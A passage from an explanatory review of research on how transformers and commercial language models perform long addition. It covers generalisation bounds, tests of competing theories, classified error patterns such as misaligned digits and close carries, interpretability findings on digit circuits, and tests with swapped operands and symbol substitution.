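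where $N$ is now the number of examples, $K$ is their maximum length, and $a(K)$ is the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ random trials. Each trial succeeds with probability $1/s$, where $s$ is the number of different tokens.

With two tokens and a threshold of 10, $a(K)$ is about 0.1% at length 10 and 59% at length 20. Doubling the length therefore improves the bound as much as collecting 600 times as many examples. Doubling it again, to 40, improves the bound by a factor of only 1.7. Henry and colleagues saw the predicted advantage of longer examples in experiments on artificial languages. Jelassi and colleagues found that a few long examples also helped in their multiplication experiments.

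None of these bounds gives the number of digits a model must train on to add 100-digit numbers. The bounds for the methods that Huang and colleagues studied do not cover ordinary addition. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) can calculate before training whether a single attention head will keep attending to the right position in longer inputs, but only when position alone determines where the head should attend. They state that their main theorem does not cover addition or sorting either.

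### Seven theories and nine position encodings

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, used the same tasks to compare seven theories of what transformers can do. Some liken a transformer to an electronic circuit, others to a counting program or a group of computers exchanging messages. The researchers trained models of three sizes with nine position encodings, using five random seeds for each combination. Training inputs had sizes from 8 to 32, and a model counted as successful if it scored at least 90% at every tested size up to 256.

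Four of the seven theories classed binary addition as easy, while C-RASP and two others classed it as hard. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can add numbers of any length by working out all the carries in parallel, so theories based on such circuits class the task as easy. No combination of model size and encoding met the standard. In a separate experiment that did not test longer inputs, a small transformer learned binary addition only at small sizes.

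C-RASP did best overall, correctly predicting 13 of the 16 results on longer inputs. The next best theory predicted 10, the same number as predicting failure on every task, since models failed on 10 of the 16. Across all the theories, predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success. Altabaa and colleagues say this is partly because theorists show that a task is easy by constructing a solution by hand, as Shaw and colleagues did for addition, and training is not guaranteed to find that solution.

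Two of C-RASP's three wrong predictions were for tasks on matching brackets with limited nesting, which it classed as easy but no model extended to longer inputs. The third was for finding an earlier copy of a token and reading what follows, which it classed as hard but models extended in 5 of the 27 combinations. Index hints rely on this operation, so C-RASP's failure to cover it matters for arithmetic. The wider version of C-RASP that Huang and colleagues used, which can use neighbouring tokens, covers some forms of the operation.

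A theory can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Several theories class parity as hard because their idealised transformers cannot represent it. In the experiments, however, the models could not even fit their training data, which points to a problem with learning. Only one of the seven theories concerns learning, and it explains the failure better. Changing any single digit of the string changes the answer, and training has difficulty finding the narrow, isolated solutions that correspond to such sensitive functions.

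Binary addition also seems to be partly a learning problem, since accuracy at the larger sizes was still rising with more data and differed widely between seeds. Different tasks needed different position encodings, which makes forecasting harder. A theory that accounted for the task, the format and the encoding would still not explain the variation between training runs, which was very large in the earlier experiment with index hints and 100-digit sums.

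## Errors on long sums and the computation behind them

The errors that commercial models make on long sums follow patterns that give some idea of how the models add. Bie and colleagues classified these errors in early 2026. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro (with and without code execution) and the open model Gemma 3 27B.

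Only the version that ran code avoided a large drop in accuracy as the numbers grew, and most of the others already made mistakes at 20 digits. About 18,000 of the 70,000 answers had one of two recognisable errors, so at least a quarter were wrong. Other prompts did not help much.

Bie and colleagues do not report how much reasoning each model could do before it answered. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can work through a problem in text that the user doesn't see, and they may do so even when asked for "just the answer".

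### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

One common error was misalignment, in which a model adds the two numbers with one of them shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, a shift of one place gives these results:

| Alignment | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 555,555 + 123,456 | 679,011 |
| First number one place too far left | 5,555,550 + 123,456 | 5,679,006 |
| Second number one place too far left | 555,555 + 1,234,560 | 1,790,115 |

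Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the result of adding the numbers with one of them shifted by up to ten places. They required only the beginning to match because models tend to make further errors later in the answer. A random answer would pass this test about one time in 50,000.

The other error occurs at a close carry, a column whose total, including any carry into it, is either 9, just too low to produce a carry, or 10, just high enough. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units total 10, so an answer that starts with 2 has missed the carry. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units total 9, so an answer that starts with 3 has added a carry that doesn't exist. Bie and colleagues classified each answer by its first wrong digit from the left.

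For each model, the table gives the number of digits in its tokens and the share of its errors that fit one of these two types. For Claude and Gemini, Bie and colleagues inferred the token size from how the token count grew with the number of digits.

| Model | Errors explained | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
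| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Close-carry errors usually made only a few digits of the answer wrong, whereas misalignment made much of it wrong. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

Models often shifted a number by the length of one token. The most common shift was three places for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and one place for the Gemini and Gemma models. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that every token held exactly three digits. This fits the experiments in which regrouping the digits raised accuracy. But models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, possibly because they had three times as many tokens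 to keep track of.

Except for GPT-5, the models nearly always shifted the same number, as if the first were longer. Bie and colleagues suggest that this comes from people's habit of writing the longer number first. In their test both numbers had the same length, so treating the first as longer could only cause errors.

### Errors that look like chance

About one column in five is a close carry in a random sum. Bie and colleagues proposed a simple model in which every other column comes out right and each close carry fails with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before. A sum with $n$ close carries then comes out right with probability

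$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$, accuracy is 82% on a 100-digit sum, which has about 20 close carries ($n = 20$), and 96% on a 20-digit sum, which has about four. The formula has the same form as the one relating exact match to answer length, except that $n$ includes only the difficult columns.

To test the formula, Bie and colleagues selected sums with 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They set $p$ for each model so that the formula matched the model's overall error rate on these sums, then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that a model gets $i$ close carries right and then fails on the next is $p(1-p)^i$. The results were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry, which fits their generally better accuracy on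 the lowest digits.

This is decent evidence that a mistake at one close carry doesn't make another more likely. But every sum in the test had 15 close carries, so the test cannot show whether $p$ stays the same as numbers grow. GPT-3's accuracy per digit fell sharply with length, and a similar fall in newer models would mean that accumulated chance errors don't fully explain their failures on longer sums. The formula also leaves out misalignment, the main error of two of the strongest models, in which a model shifts a whole number rather than making a mistake in one column.

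### Looking one digit ahead

A model that writes the highest digit first has to predict carries from columns it has not yet worked out. Baeumel and colleagues proposed that language models do this by looking at only the next column to the right. They express the idea as a rule for guessing the carry into column $i$ when adding $k$ numbers. If $t_{i-1}$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right and $c_{\max} = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$ is the largest possible carry into that column, the guess is a random choice between

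$$\left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1}+c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

For two numbers, $c_{\max}$ is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. Both expressions equal 1, so the rule correctly gives 4 as the first digit of the answer. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9 and the expressions equal 0 and 1, so the rule chooses 3 or 4 with equal probability. The correct digit is 4, because the units digits add up to 12 and produce a carry.

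Baeumel and colleagues first looked for this limit inside the models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify each digit of a three-digit answer from a model's internal state just before it began writing the answer. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which write one digit per token, the probes identified the first digit well and had some success with the second. They identified the third at most 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. In Llama-3-8B, which writes the whole answer as one token, the probes could identify all three digits.

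They then gave the single-digit models 100 sums of each of five kinds:

| Example | What determines the first digit | One column ahead is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | No carry anywhere | Yes |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | A carry from the units stops at the tens | Yes |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | The tens digits produce a carry | Yes |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | A carry from the units passes through the tens | No |
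| 256 + 142 = 398 | The tens digits add up to 9, with no carry | No |

The models did well on the first three kinds and had trouble with the last two, as the rule predicts. When they got the first digit wrong, their later digits also tended to compensate. For 246 + 155, a model that began with 3 instead of 4 usually answered 391 rather than 301, staying closer to the correct sum of 401.

The rule's predicted accuracy on the first digit is less certain than it looks. Baeumel and colleagues calculated 97.4% by treating all 19 possible digit totals, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up one time in ten, so a coin toss in those cases gives 95%. The actual scores on random sums, in per cent, were:

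| Model | No solved example | One solved example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.2 | 94.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.8 | 99.2 |

The corrected figure fits the first two models well but not Gemma-2-9B, which scored 98.8% on random sums. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that this model tends to carry in doubtful cases, because it did better than expected on sums like 246 + 155. That tendency can't explain the 98.8%, however. The units produce a carry 45% of the time, so the best fixed guess in doubtful cases is never to carry, which would be right only 55% of the time and give 95.5% accuracy overall. Gemma-2-9B must therefore have used some information from the units.

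The rule explains more about sums of several numbers. When $k$ numbers with random digits are added, for $k$ up to ten, the next column leaves the carry uncertain with probability $(k-1)/10$, which is 10% for two numbers, 30% for four and 90% for ten. Baeumel and colleagues found that accuracy on the first digit fell as $k$ rose and stayed close to the limit set by the rule. They also located a pathway in the models that supplies information about a carry from the next column, and confirmed its role by intervening on it.

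A strict one-digit limit would cause many errors on long sums. A model that guessed the carry at random whenever two digits added up to 9 would get about $0.95^{19}$, or 38%, of 20-digit sums right, and fewer than 1% of 100-digit sums.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found that a newer model, Gemma4-12B, had already worked out the second digit of its answer when it wrote the first. They tested it on sums and differences with results below 100, with its written reasoning switched off. Some directions in the model's internal state determined the digit it was about to write, while others encoded the answer without affecting that digit. They took pairs of problems whose answers had the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and replaced the second kind of information in one problem with that from the other. The first digit stayed the same, but in 77.6%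 of cases the second changed to match the other problem's answer. Because the answers had at most two digits, the test does not establish whether the model can work out more than one digit ahead.

### Heuristics and separate digits

In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) report that fewer than 5% of the attention heads in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters strongly affected arithmetic answers. These heads mostly attended to the numbers and the operation sign. Disabling them and the feed-forward layers after them, which process each position separately, cut accuracy by about 70%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the heads fetch the numbers and the feed-forward layers then work out the answer.

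Researchers disagree about what the feed-forward layers do with the numbers. According to *Modular Arithmetic*, Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models have no single algorithm for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics". In this account, individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 200 and 290, or one that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. No single pattern identifies the answer, but together they favour the right number. Bie and colleagues note that this research mainly covered Llama models and answers that fit in a single token, so it reveals little about how a model finds its place in a 50-digit number.

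*Modular Arithmetic* presents evidence for a more orderly arrangement. Its team, which includes the three researchers who proposed the one-digit lookahead, looked for neurons that responded to the digits in just one column, then copied those neurons' activity from one sum into another. For example, they ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the activity of its units neurons with that recorded during 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons control only the units digit, the model should answer 573.

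In Llama 3 8B, this changed exactly the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds, so the separation is only partial. The circuits, or groups of neurons that do one job together, included about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in the layers concerned.

Most of these tests avoided carries, but one included them. The team copied the units activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. If the circuit also handled the carry, the answer would have changed to 582. The model's answer mostly shifted towards 572, which suggests that the model computes carries elsewhere.

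The "bag of heuristics" may consist partly of pieces of these circuits. A neuron that detects even results helps determine the units digit, and one that detects results from 900 to 999 detects a hundreds digit of 9. When the team examined the most selective neurons in ten layers of Llama 3 8B, they generally found each kind of neuron in the matching circuit. The check was small and informal, but it makes the two accounts easier to reconcile, since a model can add column by column even if it computes each column from many rough clues.

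The same method found different circuits in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. For the hundreds digit, it found a large hundreds circuit, a smaller one for the tens and none for the units. This suggests that the model looks ahead only one digit, but its score on random sums requires some use of the units. The method may have missed a mechanism for the units because it searched for neurons that respond to them across many sums without carries, while the units affect the hundreds digit only when the tens add up to 9.

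Yao Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used probes to follow a sum through the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The early layers mainly held the layout of the problem, the middle layers held the digit sums and signs of carries, and the deeper layers held features of the result. Yan takes this order as evidence of computation rather than rote pattern matching. A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, so the experiments that copied activity between sums are stronger evidence.

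### Different attention heads for different lengths

In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) asked whether a model uses the same method at every length. They tested Gemma-2-2B on two numbers of one to eight digits each, with 1,000 problems for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. To find which attention heads mattered, they replaced each head's output on one problem with its output on another and measured how much the answer changed.

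Different heads were important for problems with two equally long numbers, problems in which one number had a single digit, and all other problems. Within each kind, the important heads were mostly similar. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model switches between algorithms and suggested that this helps explain why it fails to generalise.

Sun and colleagues' main example compares four-digit with eight-digit addition, but their own grouping puts sums of two four-digit numbers together with sums of two eight-digit numbers. This suggests that the model's method depends more on how the lengths of the two numbers compare than on length itself. Matching digits are at different distances from each other when one number is longer, so the model may need different heads to find them but might still add them in the same way. Sun and colleagues did not search the feed-forward layers, where other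 researchers had found the circuits for separate digits.

Gemma-2-2B also did better when the longer number came first, and the advantage grew with the number of digits. This agrees with Bie and colleagues' explanation for the direction in which models misalign numbers.

### What small models learn, and in what order

Small transformers trained only on sums can work out carries before writing anything. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer model trained on five-digit sums. For a digit in the middle of the answer, one attention head adds the two digits in that column. The other heads check for a carry from the column to the right and, in rarer cases, from the one after that. The feed-forward layer has memorised which digit to write for each of 60 combinations of these signals. In 15-digit addition, the same method produces 12 digits of the answer. *Explaining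 and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* also reports separate heads for adding digits and for using carries.

With more layers, such models can become extremely accurate at a fixed length. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) lists a two-layer model for five-digit problems that failed on one addition and 52 subtractions per million. Accuracy still depends partly on chance. Of two six-digit subtraction models with different random seeds, one failed on 2 problems in a million and the other on 3,889. These results don't cover longer numbers, but they show that transformers can be precise enough to carry reliably.

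However, models learn addition in a different order from a child. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained NanoGPT models on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000. (This is not the Zhao team that trained models with hundreds of random seeds.) The models learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. They learned the digits in this order even when they had to write the units first, and they learned more slowly overall in that format.

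This seems to happen because models learn the easiest correlations first. A high hundreds digit in one of the four numbers makes a high thousands digit in the sum more likely, so each number gives a useful clue by itself. But knowing that one number ends in 7 doesn't help predict the sum's last digit, because the other three numbers can make it any digit with equal likelihood. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues calculated the strength of these clues and found that the training loss fell sharply when a model's predictions began to reflect each one.

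They then replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random one. After hundreds of thousands of training steps, the models still got most of the lower digits wrong about 90% of the time, no better than guessing. In another experiment, with reversed answers, the training data were correct but the thousands digit was left out of the loss. Accuracy on the lower digits again stayed near chance. The models apparently had to learn the highest digit before they could learn the others, even though a child adding in columns works that digit out last.

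This seems to contradict two earlier findings. Lee and colleagues found that reversed answers made addition much easier for the same kind of model, and *Explaining and Tuning* reported slower progress on the higher digits. Both findings concern sums of two numbers, where each column has 100 possible pairs of digits, which a model can learn from examples fairly quickly. With four numbers, each column has 10,000 possible combinations. That difference may change which digit is easiest, but nobody has shown that it does.

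### Swapped numbers and unfamiliar symbols

A model that follows the rules of addition should give the same answer to $A + B$ and $B + A$, and it should still add correctly when other symbols stand for the digits. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on both points, using numbers of up to 20 digits. They also expected accuracy to stay level or fall steadily as numbers grew longer.

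The symbol test produced the most dramatic results. The prompts replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, such as Y for 7. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns instead of applying a rule. Fine-tuning results partly support this conclusion. Training Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums raised its accuracy on them from 83% to 97% but left it unable to solve any sums with symbols.

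However, the test requires the model both to translate an unfamiliar code and to add long numbers, possibly with little room for working. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 39.6% with symbols and 45.5% with digits on column-by-column addition, as judged by another language model. The original Llama model scored 0.1% and 20.4%. So a model that can add can still fail to do so in an unfamiliar notation without written steps. But written reasoning doesn't always solve the problem, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, scored 89.0% with digits and 19.8% with symbols.

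Swapping the order of the numbers also affected the answers. When Yan and colleagues had each model always pick the most likely next token, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got one order right and the other wrong in roughly 20% of 50,000 pairs. Any unreliable adder would fail this test, whatever its method. If a model gets 90% of sums right and its errors on the two orders are independent, it will get exactly one order right in 18% of pairs.

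When the models chose their tokens with some randomness, those three got one order right and the other wrong in all ten attempts for only about 0.1% of pairs. Most of their failures therefore look like instability rather than a fixed difference between $A + B$ and $B + A$. Some larger models failed this consistently on more pairs, including Llama 3.3 70B with 1,771 pairs, or 3.5%.

Yan and colleagues report that accuracy often dropped at four to six digits and recovered at eight to ten, which they take as a sign that models use different tricks for different lengths. Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B show little of this pattern. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% at four digits to 79.2% at nine, stayed within half a point of that up to 13, and fell to 57.7% at 20. Strictly looking one digit ahead would allow much lower scores, about 63% at ten digits and 38% at 20. If Qwen2.5-7B answered without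 written steps, it must have looked further ahead or guessed better than a coin toss.

Telling the models the rules of addition mostly made them worse. Across three prompts with rules and examples, Qwen2.5-7B's score for handling carries fell by about 29 points on average. The drop may be due more to the prompts than to the model, since Codex did far better on long sums when its prompt worked through every carry in detail. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to explain its method before adding left its score almost unchanged.

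### A missing procedure or an unreliable one

These results could mean that language models never learned a general procedure for addition and rely on methods that happen to work for common lengths and formats. They could also mean that the models learned a procedure but occasionally make mistakes in carrying it out. Bie and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, concluding that current models have not found a reliable way to add.

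Close carries fit the second reading better. A model that gets most columns of a 75-digit sum right, with errors scattered among the difficult ones, must be doing something more general than recalling sums. The instability under repeated sampling and the separate circuits for each digit also suggest this.

The models fail mostly when a column totals 9 or 10, which suggests that they use an approximate total to estimate whether there will be a carry. Such an estimate is safe at 15 but risky near the boundary between 9 and 10. Random slips in column addition would not produce this pattern, since a person who sometimes forgets a carry could do so just as easily at 15 as at 10. Neurons that each respond to a rough range of results would produce such errors, though nobody has traced the connection in the commercial models that Bie and colleagues tested.

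Misalignment is harder to describe as noise, because a procedure for numbers of any length has to match up their digits, and in these models that step depends on token boundaries and perhaps on which number comes first. The same step limited small transformers trained on short sums. So for the models that mostly misalign numbers, the first reading is right about how they match up digits, though the second may be right about how they add them.

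Two simple experiments would help show how far each reading holds. The first would keep the number of close carries fixed and vary the length. If the errors come only from difficult carries, accuracy should not change. The second would separate two kinds of close carry that Bie and colleagues count together. In about half of them, the column's digits add up to 9, so the outcome depends on columns further to the right. In the others, the digits add up to 8 or 10, and the next column alone determines whether there is a carry. A model that looks only one digit ahead should fail on the first kind and not on the second.

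The 2025 scores no longer show what the best models can do. GPT-6.1 Sol made almost no mistakes in Mohsenvand's 2026 test. But that test mixed sums with products and used different prompts, so the difference in scores doesn't measure progress on addition alone. A high score may also depend on writing out the steps. To test whether newer models are better at adding in a single pass, researchers would have to give them Bie and colleagues' sums with reasoning and code switched off.
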